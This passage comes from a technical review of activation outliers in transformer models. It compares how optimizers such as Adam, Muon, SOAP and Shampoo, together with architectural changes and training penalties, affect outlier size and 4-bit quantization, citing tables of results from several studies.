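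These figures appear to come from the one-trillion-token models, since they differ from those in the 100-billion-token ablation. If so, longer training made the OSP model harder to quantize by simple rounding, raising its 4-bit perplexity from 19.6 to 45.9. Residual-stream outliers can't easily explain this, because kurtosis stayed low.

### What the optimizers cost

Park and colleagues chose Muon over SOAP and Shampoo because of cost. They compared the optimizers on 256 of Google's TPU v4 chips. The memory column gives a theoretical count of stored numbers per layer, for a model of width d:

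| Optimizer | Throughput relative to Adam | Memory per layer | Time to compile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 100% | 36d² | 2.5 minutes |
| Muon | 97.9% | 24d² | 3.8 minutes |
| Shampoo | 75.5% | 113d² | 24 minutes |
| SOAP | not given | 101d² | at least 3 hours |

A Llama-style layer has about 12d² weights. Adam requires storing the weights and two running averages, for a total of 36d² values. Muon needs only one running average, which reduces the total to 24d² and accounts for OSP's saving of a third. The saving in total memory is smaller because this count leaves out activations, gradients and the embedding layers, which still use Adam. For SOAP, the matrices P, N, A and B add about 65d².

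The long compile times are also why Park and colleagues didn't train models with SOAP or Shampoo for comparison. They can therefore show that Muon is more efficient than these optimizers, but not that it prevents outliers better.

Muon's overhead depends heavily on the set-up. Adam processes each weight separately, so developers can divide its work among chips however they like. Muon needs whole matrices, which the chips may first have to assemble from pieces. *MuonBP* reports that this reduces throughput by 5% to 10% when a model is split across devices, while *DMuon* (2026) keeps Muon's average step time within 2% of AdamW's by distributing the work better. According to *Gram Newton-Schulz*, Muon's orthogonalization takes between 2% and 17% of total training time. The 2% reported for OSP is near the low end.

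*Factored One-sided Adam-Moment for Practical and Scalable SOAP* (Yu, Heo and colleagues, 2026) compared running times on a GPT-2 model with 760 million parameters. For the same number of steps, Muon took 1.15 times as long as AdamW, and SOAP took 2.31 times as long. Muon needed fewer steps to reach AdamW's final loss, so it got there in about the same time as AdamW, but SOAP needed more than twice as long. The optimizer's own memory, not counting the weights, is half as large for Muon as for AdamW, and about 4.5 times as large for SOAP.

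Their own optimizer, FOAM, reduces SOAP's computation by rotating only the input side of each weight matrix. It took 1.17 times as long as AdamW. The paper is about computation and loss, but rotating only one side could also affect outliers. When a matrix writes to the residual stream, the stream is on the output side, where FOAM scales each stored coordinate separately. By the rotation argument, FOAM breaks the symmetry that SOAP's updates to these matrices preserve, so it might bring outliers back.

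Khona and colleagues at NVIDIA trained multi-billion-parameter models on trillions of tokens with Muon and SOAP, and both optimizers consistently outperformed AdamW. SOAP's loss spiked at very large batch sizes until they updated its axes at every step and changed how it estimates them. The trained comparison missing from OSP is therefore feasible, at least for organizations with enough hardware.

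### Attention sinks without outliers

*Quantizable Transformers* had explained massive activations as a by-product of attention sinks. When an attention head has nothing useful to add, it can put its weight on an unimportant token whose contribution is close to zero. The other tokens' weights must then be almost zero, and on this account the network achieves that by making their scores extremely negative, which produces huge activations.

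The OSP model has attention sinks but no massive activations. Park and colleagues searched for activations more than six standard deviations from the mean and found them in the Adam model, mostly on delimiters and similar tokens, but not in the OSP model. Many of the OSP model's heads still concentrated their attention on the first tokens.

The two models produce their sinks differently. In the Adam model's sink heads, the queries and keys have very large values in a few coordinates, and most tokens get negative scores. In the OSP model, the large values are spread over many coordinates, and the scores are more balanced between the sink and the other tokens.

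A strong attention sink doesn't need extreme values, as long as many coordinates contribute to its score, because softmax depends only on differences between scores. A sink competing with 1,000 tokens that have equal scores gets 99% of the attention if its own score is 11.5 higher. In a head of width 64, a query and a key whose coordinates are all 1.2 produce a score of 11.5. Park and colleagues suggest that Adam-trained models rely on extreme values because their training already favors concentrating activations in a few coordinates. They call this analysis preliminary, and it compares only two models.

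Sun and colleagues separated the two phenomena in a different way, keeping AdamW and changing the normalization of their 7-billion-parameter models. The largest activation fell from 3,818 to between 92 and 520, but the sink ratio, which is the share of attention heads with a strong sink, hardly fell at all:

| Normalization | Sink ratio |
|---|---|
| Before each layer (pre-norm) | 46.0% |
| Before and after each layer | 44.7% |
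| After each layer, and on queries and keys | 42.0% |
| DynamicTanh | 61.0% |

Outliers can also exist without sinks, as they did in the GPT-2 models that Kaul and colleagues trained with Adam and softmax-1.

In ordinary pre-norm models, massive activations seem to help create sinks. Sun and colleagues found that a massive activation dominates its token's vector so completely that, after RMSNorm, the vectors of all such tokens are nearly the same. Their keys are then nearly identical too, which makes them easy for queries to match. A model without massive activations must distinguish its sink tokens in some other way. In the DynamicTanh model, the first token still served as the sink, but Sun and colleagues did not determine how the model distinguished it.

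## Other optimizers and recipes since 2025

Park and colleagues compared only Adam and Muon, and He and colleagues left larger tests of second-order optimizers such as Shampoo to future work. Researchers have since measured outliers in models of up to 1.7 billion parameters trained with several other optimizers. In these models, the optimizer strongly affects how large activations become, but outlier size poorly predicts how well a model quantizes.

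### Six optimizers at equal loss

Vlassis, Ashkboos and colleagues (*Beyond Outliers*) trained models with 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters using AdamW, Muon, Shampoo, SOAP, PSGD (which, like Shampoo, adapts to the curvature of the loss) and Scion (a relative of Muon). They tuned the learning rate separately for each optimizer and trained on about 20 tokens per parameter.

They quantized checkpoints that had reached the same validation loss (2.75 for the 760-million-parameter models and 2.57 for the largest) so that differences in quality wouldn't affect the comparison. They rounded the weights and inputs of every linear layer to 4 bits, with one scale per row. The table shows the results after quantization, with accuracy averaged over three multiple-choice benchmarks where random guessing would score about 33%.

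| Optimizer | Accuracy, 760M | Loss, 760M | Accuracy, 1.5B | Loss, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 59.2 | 3.48 | 62.5 | 3.77 |
| Muon | 50.0 | 4.93 | 47.8 | 9.73 |
| Shampoo | 59.3 | 3.22 | 63.9 | 3.64 |
| SOAP | 46.2 | 6.32 | not trained | not trained |
| PSGD | 52.1 | 3.78 | not trained | not trained |
| Scion | 53.7 | 3.76 | not trained | not trained |

The largest Muon model did worst, with its perplexity rising from about 13 to about 17,000, while Shampoo's rose only to 38. Yet Muon consistently had the lowest max-median ratio of the six optimizers, and Shampoo had the highest. In the 760-million-parameter models, neither this ratio nor kurtosis correlated much with accuracy after quantization.

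That correlation comes from six models of one size, with outliers measured only at the output of the last block. The ranking also changes with model size. At 50 million parameters, SOAP quantized best and AdamW worst. Still, the measure is not much use for choosing an optimizer, because it ranks the worst of the three largest models above the best.

### How rounding errors travel

Vlassis and colleagues explain the mismatch by following the error through the network. Let h be a module's output in the original model and h + Δ its output in the quantized one. They split Δ exactly into a part a, caused by the error already present in the module's input, and a part b, caused by rounding inside the module itself. Dividing squared lengths by ‖h‖² gives

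‖Δ‖²/‖h‖² = ‖a‖²/‖h‖² + ‖b‖²/‖h‖² + 2a·b/‖h‖²

In nearly every module, the first error term was by far the largest. Outliers mainly affect the second term, by making the rounding steps coarser, so a measure of outliers doesn't capture most of the final error.

What matters more is whether each layer enlarges or shrinks the error it receives. If a linear layer with matrix W receives a signal h and an error ε, the squared relative error grows by roughly

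(‖Wε‖/‖ε‖)² / (‖Wh‖/‖h‖)²

This factor, the gain, compares how much W stretches the error with how much it stretches the signal. Linear layers trained with Muon had the highest gain, and those trained with AdamW and Shampoo had the lowest.

The reason may be that Muon gives every direction of its update the same size, which could leave weight matrices that stretch all directions by more similar amounts. Suppose the signal lies in a direction that W stretches by 3, and the error is spread evenly over 100 directions. If W stretches the other 99 directions by only 0.3, the gain is 0.02. If it stretches all of them by 3, the gain is 1. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Shampoo's update is identical to Muon's when neither optimizer uses past gradients, and Shampoo's models had low gain.

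### Why Muon helped in one study and hurt in another

Park and colleagues found that Muon made 4-bit models much better, at least in combination with their other changes. Much of the contrast with *Beyond Outliers* comes from the AdamW baselines. Park and colleagues' 1.4-billion-parameter Adam model fell almost to chance accuracy at 4 bits, whereas the 1.5-billion-parameter AdamW model that Vlassis and colleagues trained for *Beyond Outliers* kept most of its accuracy. Vlassis and colleagues trained on far fewer tokens and used the OLMo2 architecture, which applies QK-Norm and normalizes each layer's output before adding it to the residual stream. Earlier experiments linked both features to smaller outliers. Muon therefore probably had less room to reduce outliers in their models, and its higher gain mattered more.

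Shampoo's high max-median ratio is harder to reconcile with the theory, since the textbook version of Shampoo treats all directions alike. But the OLMo2 design applies per-channel scales to everything its layers write to the residual stream, which lets any optimizer favor single coordinates. The tuned learning rates also differ between optimizers, and higher rates raised the ratio for all of them. So the result doesn't refute the rotation argument, but it shows that replacing AdamW with a rotation-equivariant optimizer can leave a model with larger outliers.

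Muon's disadvantage nearly disappears when the model is trained with 4-bit rounding from the start. With a method that also applies a Hadamard transform to weights and inputs, the 1.5-billion-parameter models scored 67.3 with Shampoo, 67.1 with Muon and 66.8 with AdamW. Shampoo still lost the least relative to its own full-precision model (1.2%), followed by AdamW (1.6%) and Muon (3.0%).

### Activation sizes with the Spectral Sphere optimizer

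Xie, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Controlled LLM Training on Spectral Sphere*, propose an optimizer that limits activations by limiting the weights. Muon controls the size of each update, but the weights themselves can still grow. The Spectral Sphere optimizer also fixes the largest singular value of every hidden weight matrix at

R = c √(d_out/d_in)

where d_in and d_out are the widths of the layer's input and output. The root mean square of the output is then at most c times that of the input, whatever the width. At each step the optimizer rescales the matrix to this radius, finds its leading singular vectors u and v, and orthogonalizes M + λuvᵀ instead of the momentum M. It chooses λ so that the step leaves the largest singular value unchanged to first order. With λ = 0 the step is Muon's.

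One study compared AdamW, Muon and the Spectral Sphere optimizer by training a 1.7-billion-parameter model with the Qwen3 architecture on 100 billion tokens. Under AdamW, the largest activations in the attention layers and the root mean square of activations in the feed-forward layers both reached about 100 times the values seen under Muon or the Spectral Sphere optimizer. Activations drifted slightly during training under Muon and stayed constant under the Spectral Sphere optimizer.

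This is strong evidence that the optimizer affects the size of activations, but weak evidence about outlier dimensions. If every coordinate grew by the same factor, the maximum and root mean square would rise but kurtosis wouldn't change. The new constraint also doesn't rule out outliers, since a vector of width 2,048 with a root mean square of 2 can still have a single coordinate of 90.

Step size probably explains part of the difference. All three optimizers used a learning rate of 0.005, the best value for AdamW. At equal learning rates, AdamW can change each weight far more per step than Muon does.

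Xie and colleagues also report that the residual stream remained the main source of outliers, even with the hidden matrices under control. This is expected from the rotation argument, because their embedding and output layers still receive Adam-style updates and the Qwen3 architecture has per-channel scales.

Muon reached AdamW's final loss in 12% fewer steps, and the Spectral Sphere optimizer reached it in 19% fewer. Xie and colleagues described the 19% reduction at ICML 2026 as a speed-up of 1.24 times. But the Spectral Sphere optimizer's steps take 14% longer than AdamW's, so it saves about 8% of the training time, compared with 10% for Muon.

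### Large models trained with Muon

Moonshot AI used Muon for its Moonlight models and then for Kimi K2, a much larger open model. For Moonlight, it multiplied Muon's updates by 0.2 times the square root of the weight matrix's longer side, so that the updates have about the same root-mean-square size as AdamW's. Developers can then reuse the learning rates and weight decay they tuned for AdamW.

Xie and colleagues cite Kimi K2 as an example of attention scores that exploded despite Muon. Each score is a product of a query and a key, so it can quadruple if the largest singular values of the query and key weight matrices both double. This growth can happen in any set of axes, so Muon's rotation symmetry doesn't prevent it, and we can't infer from it whether Kimi K2 has outlier dimensions. Moonshot released the weights, so anyone with enough hardware could compare the kurtosis of the model's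 residual stream before and after a random rotation. Kimi K2 is much larger than the 1.4-billion-parameter models of Park and colleagues, but the test would be less controlled because there is no matching model trained with AdamW.

### Outliers that settle during training

In *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining*, Dong, Fan and colleagues tracked how outlier coordinates became fixed in models trained with NVFP4, a 4-bit number format. Between about steps 400 and 5,400, the largest activations moved from one coordinate to another. By step 15,000, they had settled in a small, fixed set of "hot channels".

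Hot-Channel Patch uses this stability to reduce rounding errors. It periodically identifies the hot channels, computes what rounding removed from them and adds it back. In a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on 60 billion tokens, combining this method with higher precision for a few sensitive operations cut the loss gap between 4-bit and 16-bit training from 0.94% to 0.58%.

The time course fits the Adam explanation, but it also fits any other process that reinforces small early differences between coordinates. Dong and colleagues instead attribute the outliers to the architecture, specifically to softmax, the gates in linear attention, and SwiGLU, a common feed-forward design that multiplies two projections of the same input. During training, the weight vectors that produce each pair of projections became more similar. If both projections are 30, their product is about 900, so this alignment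 turns moderately large values into extreme ones. The rotation argument doesn't apply to these coordinates in SwiGLU's hidden layer.

### S2D: shrinking the largest singular values

Two recent remedies keep Adam and change what it minimizes. The first, *S2D*, is for models that developers have already trained. Chavan, Lele and colleagues start from the singular value decomposition of a weight matrix, which writes coordinate i of a layer's output as

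yᵢ = Σᵣ σᵣ uᵢᵣ (vᵣ · x)

where σᵣ are the singular values, uᵢᵣ is the i-th entry of the r-th left singular vector and vᵣ is the r-th right singular vector. They measure what share of the sum of absolute terms comes from the first few.

They compared three vision encoders with the same architecture: CLIP, SigLIP and the more extensively trained SigLIP2. In the fifth layer, the first term contributed 5% of the largest activation in CLIP, 3% in SigLIP and 93% in SigLIP2. The largest singular value was 3.1 in CLIP, 4.9 in SigLIP and 10.8 in SigLIP2. They conclude that prolonged training with AdamW increases the leading singular values, which produce the outliers.

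The first half of this claim needs a comparison with another optimizer, and the three encoders also differ in training data and loss functions. The second half leaves out a condition. A large σ₁ permits a long output vector, but for a single coordinate to stand out, the first left singular vector must also be concentrated on that coordinate. Singular values don't change under rotation, so they can't explain that concentration. The activations also feed into a nonlinearity, which already makes the coordinate axes special.

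*S2D* can work even if this account of the cause is incomplete. Ordinary weight decay shrinks each singular value in proportion to its size, while *S2D* shrinks it in proportion to the square of its size. Under *S2D*, a singular value of 10 therefore shrinks 100 times as fast as a value of 1, rather than 10 times as fast. Every 100 steps, the method checks each layer and applies the penalty only where at most three terms account for 95% of the largest activation.

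Chavan and colleagues fine-tuned SigLIP2 for ten epochs on ImageNet with and without this penalty. The penalty reduced the largest activation in the ninth layer from 1,166 to 615. Accuracy stayed at 85.0% in full precision and rose from 65.6% to 73.0% at 4 bits. When they penalized singular values without first selecting layers, 4-bit accuracy dropped to 40.1%. Many large singular values must therefore be useful to the network. In a small language model, the selective penalty raised 8-bit accuracy on GSM8K from 24.0% to 26.2% but lowered full-precision accuracy from 29.2% to 28.2%.

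They also fine-tuned SigLIP2 with Muon, and large outliers remained. This fits the earlier point that an optimizer that doesn't favor the axes won't necessarily undo an existing alignment with them. To benefit from Muon's symmetry, developers probably have to use it from the start of pretraining.

### TWEO: a penalty on large activations

Liang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *TWEO*, add a penalty on large activations to the training loss. For each activation x at the output of a transformer block, the penalty is

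0.01 · (|x|/3)⁴

averaged over all coordinates, tokens and blocks. The fourth power makes small values almost free. If one of 1,280 coordinates is 10 on every token in every block, it adds about 0.001 to the loss. If it is 50, it adds about 0.6, which is far too much for a model to accept.

*TWEO* (2026) tested its penalty on GPT-2 models with up to 7 billion parameters. At 1.6 billion, the penalty reduced the largest activation during training from 32,889 to 19. Models with the penalty could be trained in an 8-bit floating-point format with one scale per tensor, while models without it collapsed. At 7 billion parameters, 8-bit training processed 36% more steps per hour than 16-bit training. According to the paper's supplement, computing the penalty adds 1% to 3% to training time.

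Most of the quantization damage that *TWEO* prevents seems to come from massive activations, not outlier dimensions. The 1.6-billion-parameter model trained without TWEO's penalty had a perplexity of 13.8 before quantization. After 8-bit quantization, its perplexity was 1,873 with one scale for all activations and 22 with a separate scale for each token. Separate scales could not have helped so much if nearly every token had contained an extreme value, as happens with outlier dimensions. The model trained with the penalty had a perplexity of 13.1 after quantization, even with a single scale.

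The *TWEO* penalty, like kurtosis, uses fourth powers, so it depends on the choice of axes. In the earlier example with 1,279 coordinates of size 1 and one of 50, a random rotation reduces the penalty from 0.6 to about 0.003 without changing the vector's length. A model could therefore satisfy the penalty either by shrinking a large component or by rotating it away from the axes, and you can't tell from the largest activation which happened.

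Liang and colleagues trace extreme activation values to alignment between weight matrices rather than to properties of the text. Their main evidence against a textual cause is a test of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, on 10,000 inputs. The largest activation averaged 1,690 on real text and 1,622 on random tokens, while a model with random weights stayed below 10. In one vision transformer, they account for a value of 880 in a feed-forward layer's output by multiplying three numbers: the leading singular value of the first matrix (18.2), the alignment of the second matrix's row with the corresponding output direction (9.2), and the alignment of the input with the corresponding input direction (5.6). The product is 938, or 884 once the nonlinearity is included.

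This shows that the trained weights produce extreme values on almost any input, but not that the weights would have developed this way on any data. Testing that would require training a model on random tokens. Even random sequences have a first token, where massive activations usually occur whatever the content. In the image classifier of He and colleagues, outliers did depend on how the training data had been prepared. Liang and colleagues name the optimization algorithm and the architecture as contributors to the alignment, but they don't test the algorithm's role.

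### How later papers cite the Adam explanation

Elhage and colleagues blamed Adam only "provisionally", but later descriptions are often firmer. Caples and Neuhaus state the conclusion in their title, *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*, with some justification, because they ran the comparison with SGD that the original study lacked. A later LessWrong post, *Content based privilege transformer residual streams*, is as cautious as the original study, noting that Anthropic "stopped short" of calling Adam the full explanation.

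*S2D* makes the strongest claim, describing outliers as preventable artifacts of AdamW. It credits Elhage and colleagues with demonstrating Adam's role, although they never changed the optimizer, and says Muon's developers proposed it to reduce outliers and stabilize training. It also misreports a figure from Dettmers and colleagues, stating that outliers can be 150,000 times as large as typical activations, when 150,000 was the number of outlier values in one sequence.

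*Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* cites Dettmers and colleagues to support the view that outliers are often necessary for a model's capability. Dettmers and colleagues showed that a trained model fails when its outliers are removed, but their experiment did not show whether a model could have learned to do without them.

The Adam explanation directly shaped only a few of the methods covered so far. Kaul and colleagues cite Anthropic's study, and Park and colleagues cite both it and the post by Caples and Neuhaus. Both groups changed the optimizer specifically to prevent outliers. The optimizers that others developed for speed turned out to be useful for testing the theory:

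| Method | Main purpose | Role of the Adam explanation |
|---|---|---|
| OrthoAdam | prevent outliers | basis of the design |
| Outlier-Safe Pre-Training | prevent outliers | reason for replacing Adam |
| S2D | repair AdamW-trained models | background; the method targets singular values |
| TWEO | train and run models at 8 bits | none; the method penalizes any large value |
| Hot-Channel Patch | train models at 4 bits | none; the method corrects rounding errors |
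| Shampoo and SOAP | learn in fewer steps | none |
| Muon | learn in fewer steps | none |
| Spectral Sphere | learn faster and keep activations bounded | none |

Developers can adopt Muon for its speed alone, so its spread is not evidence that they accept the Adam explanation. Many also keep Adam on the embeddings and keep per-channel scales in the normalization layers, and either choice can bring outliers back. *Survey of Optimizers* proposes judging training optimizers by their outliers and by how well the finished model quantizes, as well as by loss, time and memory. The results for Shampoo and Muon at 4 bits suggest measuring outliers and quantization separately, since the optimizer with the smaller outliers produced the model that quantized worse.

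## Interventions on trained models and whether outliers do useful work

Most of the recipes described so far treat outliers as a defect. On the rival view, they help the network.

### Deleting outliers from a trained model

The oldest evidence for this view comes from Kovaleva and colleagues, who damaged models by zeroing outlier coordinates. BERT-base, described earlier, was one of the milder cases. In RoBERTa, a retrained version of BERT, zeroing 48 scales and offsets raised the loss from 1.99 to 7.85. Doing the same to random coordinates raised it only to 2.00.

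Another experiment in the same study seems to show the opposite. Kovaleva and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base on eight language tasks and disabled its two outlier coordinates either before or after fine-tuning. Disabling them afterwards lowered scores by 8.6 to 44.1 points, while disabling them beforehand lowered scores by at most 2.9. So a trained network depends on its outliers, but four epochs of fine-tuning with them disabled remove most of that dependence. The experiment doesn't show whether the network learned to work without a large component or rebuilt one elsewhere.

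### Word frequency

In *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022) proposed that outliers reflect how unevenly words occur. In BERT and RoBERTa, values in the outlier coordinates correlate with the token's frequency in the training data much more than values in random coordinates do. The researchers found no outliers in a protein model and a speech model, perhaps because both have vocabularies of only 30 to 40 tokens. But they found them in a vision transformer, which has no words, so word frequency can't be the only cause.

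When Puccetti and colleagues disabled the outliers, BERT predicted common tokens more often. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, found the reverse in most of the eight newer models they tested. They looked only at the last layer and had each model predict the next token for 50,000 passages, with and without its outlier coordinates:

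| Model | Outlier coordinates | Accuracy | Distinct tokens predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 36 | 43.0% → 34.3% | 7,504 → 11,116 |
| Qwen-14B | 38 | 49.9% → 32.2% | 8,171 → 11,233 |
| Gemma-9B | 6 | 48.4% → 48.0% | 8,229 → 8,539 |
| StableLM-12B | 23 | 49.4% → 30.2% | 8,029 → 1,821 |

When they kept only the 36 outlier coordinates of Pythia-12B and zeroed the rest, the model predicted "the" for 15,272 of the 50,000 passages.

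A token's score is the dot product of the last activation vector with that token's row of the output matrix. If one coordinate of the vector is always close to 10, a row entry of 0.3 for "the" adds about 3 to its score on every passage, and an entry of −0.1 for a rare word subtracts about 1. The coordinate thus raises the scores of common words by a roughly fixed amount, which the other coordinates can outweigh when the context favors a different word.

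This explanation doesn't apply to every layer or model. Most last-layer outliers are not outliers in earlier layers, and removing them hardly affected Gemma-9B or OPT-13B. Macocco and colleagues suggest that their results differ from the BERT study's because BERT is a different kind of model and the two studies defined outliers differently.

### Attention heads that do nothing

*Quantizable Transformers* traces outliers to attention heads that have no update to make and need very large gaps between scores to give most tokens almost no weight. In the last layers of a fine-tuned BERT-base, over 97% of outlier values fell on separator tokens, full stops and commas.

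The paper gives two reasons why the values become so extreme. LayerNorm shrinks large inputs, so the preceding feed-forward layer has to produce an enormous value to create a large gap. Softmax weights also never reach zero, so the gradient keeps widening the gap as long as training continues.

To test this, Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort replaced each attention weight a with 1.03a − 0.03 and clipped the result to between 0 and 1. Any weight below about 0.029 becomes exactly zero and passes back no gradient. In BERT-base, this change reduced the largest activation from 735 to 20 and average kurtosis from 3,076 to 80. Perplexity improved slightly, from 4.49 to 4.41. After 8-bit quantization it was 4.55, compared with 1,294 for the ordinary model.

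Because the optimizer stayed the same, this is good evidence that what attention has to do affects how large activations become. But nearly all these values occurred on delimiters, which makes them massive activations. Qwen3-Next and GPT-OSS have other ways to let an attention head do nothing, and both still have outlier dimensions on ordinary tokens.

### How one large coordinate shrinks the others

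Qiu and colleagues, most of them from Alibaba's Qwen team, also propose a function for outlier dimensions. They suggest that a large coordinate acts through normalization to control the size of all the others, which they call outlier-driven rescaling. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) had made a similar proposal for attention, where a sink token takes up attention weight but contributes almost nothing, and so shrinks the head's output.

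Take a vector (1, −1, 1, h) and an RMSNorm with per-channel scales (1, 1, 1, 0.01). The table shows what happens as h grows:

| h | Root mean square | First three coordinates after RMSNorm | Fourth coordinate after RMSNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | ±1.00 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 1.7 | ±0.58 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 5.1 | ±0.20 | 0.02 |
| 30 | 15.0 | ±0.07 | 0.02 |

The network can change h to adjust how strongly a token's other features reach the next layer. The small scale on the fourth coordinate matters because, if it were 1, the output would have a root mean square of 1 for every h, and the large coordinate would dominate the output.

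Qiu and colleagues prove a general version. Let r be the outlier's share of the vector's length, Γ the largest per-channel scale and εΓ the outlier's own scale. Then

RMS(output) ≤ Γ √((1 − r²) + ε²r²)

For r = 0.99 and ε = 0.006, the right-hand side is 0.14Γ. Their trained models have the small scales this requires, such as 0.004 for coordinate 304.

### The Qwen experiments

Qiu and colleagues then trained variants of a 2-billion-parameter model on 120 billion tokens each. These are the most informative runs:

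| Change to the model | Largest activation | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6,000 | 1.964 |
| Clip activations at 10 or 100 | – | diverged |
| Clip activations at 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.970 |
| DynamicTanh instead of RMSNorm | 73 | 2.216 |
| Sigmoid instead of swish in the feed-forward layers | 1,300 | 1.975 |
| Gated attention | 2,800 | 1.957 |
| Gated attention, clip at 10 | 10 | 1.960 |
| Gated attention and PreAffine | 640 | 1.954 |
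| Gated attention and GatedNorm | 430 | 1.951 |

With DynamicTanh, a large value in one coordinate can't shrink the others. The outliers almost disappeared, but the model got much worse: its loss was 0.252 higher than the unmodified model's. Qiu and colleagues report an increase of 0.259, which is measured against the gated-attention model.

PreAffine multiplies each coordinate by a learned number just before RMSNorm, so a moderate value in the residual stream can become large inside the normalization layer and shrink the other coordinates there. In one model, part of the outlier had moved from the activations into this learned multiplier, which reached 7.19 for coordinate 1326, while the ordinary scale after normalization was only 0.06.

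GatedNorm provides the rescaling directly. It takes the output y of RMSNorm and computes

y′ = sigmoid(W₂ swish(W₁ y)) ⊙ y

where W₁ reduces y to 16 numbers and W₂ expands them again. This adds 3.7 million parameters, about 0.2% of the model. Together with gated attention it gave a largest activation of 430 and a lower loss than the unmodified model.

Qiu and colleagues also tried a gate that multiplies the whole vector by a single number. It reduced outlier dimensions about as much as the full gate but barely improved performance. This supports their hypothesis, because an outlier acting through RMSNorm can also only scale the vector by a single number. The result also suggests that GatedNorm lowers loss by adjusting coordinates separately rather than by reducing outliers.

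The gains also appeared in a model with 24.6 billion parameters, 2.7 billion of them active for each token. GatedNorm raised the model's average score on 11 benchmarks from 52.7 to 54.8, though over a third of the gain came from one mathematics benchmark. After quantization to 4 bits with SmoothQuant, the average was 51.2 without GatedNorm and 53.6 with it, so most of the advantage existed before quantization.

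### How strong the Qwen evidence is

The clipping results are limited evidence that outlier dimensions do useful work. Clipping activations at 100 made training diverge only when the model used ordinary attention, which produces massive activations. With gated attention, clipping at 10 raised the loss by only 0.003. Qiu and colleagues report one value per configuration, so a difference this small could be chance. Clipping also blocks the gradient through the clipped coordinates, which might destabilize training by itself.

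DynamicTanh did as well as pre-norm in the models of Sun and colleagues, so it doesn't always do harm. The Qwen model with DynamicTanh converged only at a learning rate of 0.0005, about a ninth of the baseline's, which may account for part of its higher loss. Adding gates to its attention and DynamicTanh layers brought the loss down to 1.969, close to the unmodified model's.

Qiu and colleagues say they used Adam throughout, and they count it as an advantage that their changes reduce outliers without replacing the optimizer. Their study therefore shows that outliers under Adam shrink when the architecture has another way to rescale. It can't show whether a model trained with SGD or Muon would need outliers. They also leave open why networks need the rescaling.

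*Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* describes an architectural test in which the model has a protected channel, separate from its working stream, from which it reads its answer. This channel developed an outlier in the same coordinate as the working stream, concentrated on the start token. If outliers were just a by-product of intermediate work, the channel should have stayed free of them. The outlier could be useful in both places, or the same training bias could act on both.

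### Size and axis alignment are separate questions

Usefulness can explain why a network has a large component but not why that component lies on a coordinate axis, which the optimizer can explain. RMSNorm divides by a multiple of the whole vector's length, so a component of length 50 shrinks everything else by the same factor whether it lies along coordinate 7 or in a random direction. A large component can also raise the output scores of common words from any direction, because the output matrix computes those scores as dot products.

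Per-channel scales are a partial exception. A scale of 0.004 can suppress a single coordinate after normalization, but not a component spread over all of them. Putting the large component on an axis is therefore useful in a network with such scales, whichever optimizer trains it. This might help explain why Park and colleagues' model trained with Muon throughout still had an excess kurtosis of 361. The benefit may be small, though, because the reading matrix that follows can ignore any direction perpendicular to its rows. Outliers also appeared in He and colleagues' models without learned scales.

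The clipping experiments do not separate the two questions. If each of 2,048 coordinates is limited to a magnitude of 10, a component along a single axis can have a length of at most 10, but one spread evenly across all the coordinates can reach about 453 (10 · √2048). A network could therefore keep a large component within the limit by rotating it away from the axes.

The two explanations do conflict if large components are "essential for transformer training", to quote the Qwen study's title. In that case, models with low kurtosis and good performance, such as the Outlier-Safe model, must have large components in some other direction. If they have none, the functional explanation is wrong, at least for those models.

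### Why low kurtosis doesn't settle the question

A large component in a random direction leaves per-token kurtosis near 3, whatever its length c. For example, if we add a component with c = 5,000 to a vector of 1,280 Gaussian coordinates with standard deviation 1, the kurtosis is still about 3, even though the component accounts for more than 99.99% of the squared length.

In *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026), a Hadamard rotation lowered the excess kurtosis of the inputs to the attention layers of Llama-3.2-3B from 24.4 to −0.02 without changing any vector's length.

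To detect a large component in any direction, we need a quantity that rotation can't change. Let X contain one activation vector per row, for n tokens, and compute

M = XᵀX/n

Rotating the stream by R turns M into RMRᵀ, which has the same eigenvalues. The largest eigenvalue divided by the sum of all of them is the largest share of the mean squared length that any one direction carries. With c = 50, this separates cases that kurtosis can't:

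| Activations | Per-token kurtosis | Share of the largest direction |
|---|---|---|
| Component of 50 on one axis | 560 | 66% |
| Component of 50 in a fixed random direction | 3 | 66% |
| No large component | 3 | 0.08% |

Researchers often look for outlier dimensions using the covariance matrix, which subtracts each coordinate's mean over tokens. This can hide outliers, because a coordinate that is 50 on every token has no variance. *The Curse and Blessing of Mean Bias in FP4-Quantized LLM Training* (2026) finds that the mean contributes much of the size of the largest outliers late in training. *OffQ* (2026), a quantization method, assumes that activations have zero mean and finds outlier directions from the covariance matrix. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) avoids the problem by treating the mean and the remaining variance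 as separate causes.

Massive activations can also distort tests for outlier dimensions. If one token in 1,000 has an activation of 2,000 and the rest have none, the largest direction still accounts for 76% of the total. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) identifies massive activations as the main reason a few directions dominate the middle layers of language models. A test for outlier dimensions should therefore exclude the first token and any other token with a massive activation.

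### Who has made the measurement

Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made the closest comparison of optimizers in *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*. They computed the singular values of the activations in each layer of a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model and a 22-million-parameter vision transformer. Their squares are proportional to the eigenvalues of M. Effective rank is roughly the number of directions the activations use, and it is 1 if they all lie along a single direction.

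| Optimizer | GPT-2: effective rank | GPT-2: share of top ten directions | Vision: effective rank | Vision: share of top ten directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 11.1 | 86.3% | 1.9 | 96.4% |
| SGD | not trained | not trained | 3.4 | 92.0% |
| Muon | 16.0 | 82.7% | 6.9 | 89.0% |

A few directions dominate under every optimizer, including SGD, whose update rule doesn't depend on the choice of coordinate axes. The optimizer has some effect on the spectrum, which is most concentrated under Adam. Ruan and colleagues don't report kurtosis, so we can't tell how closely these directions align with the coordinate axes. Their results may also include massive activations.

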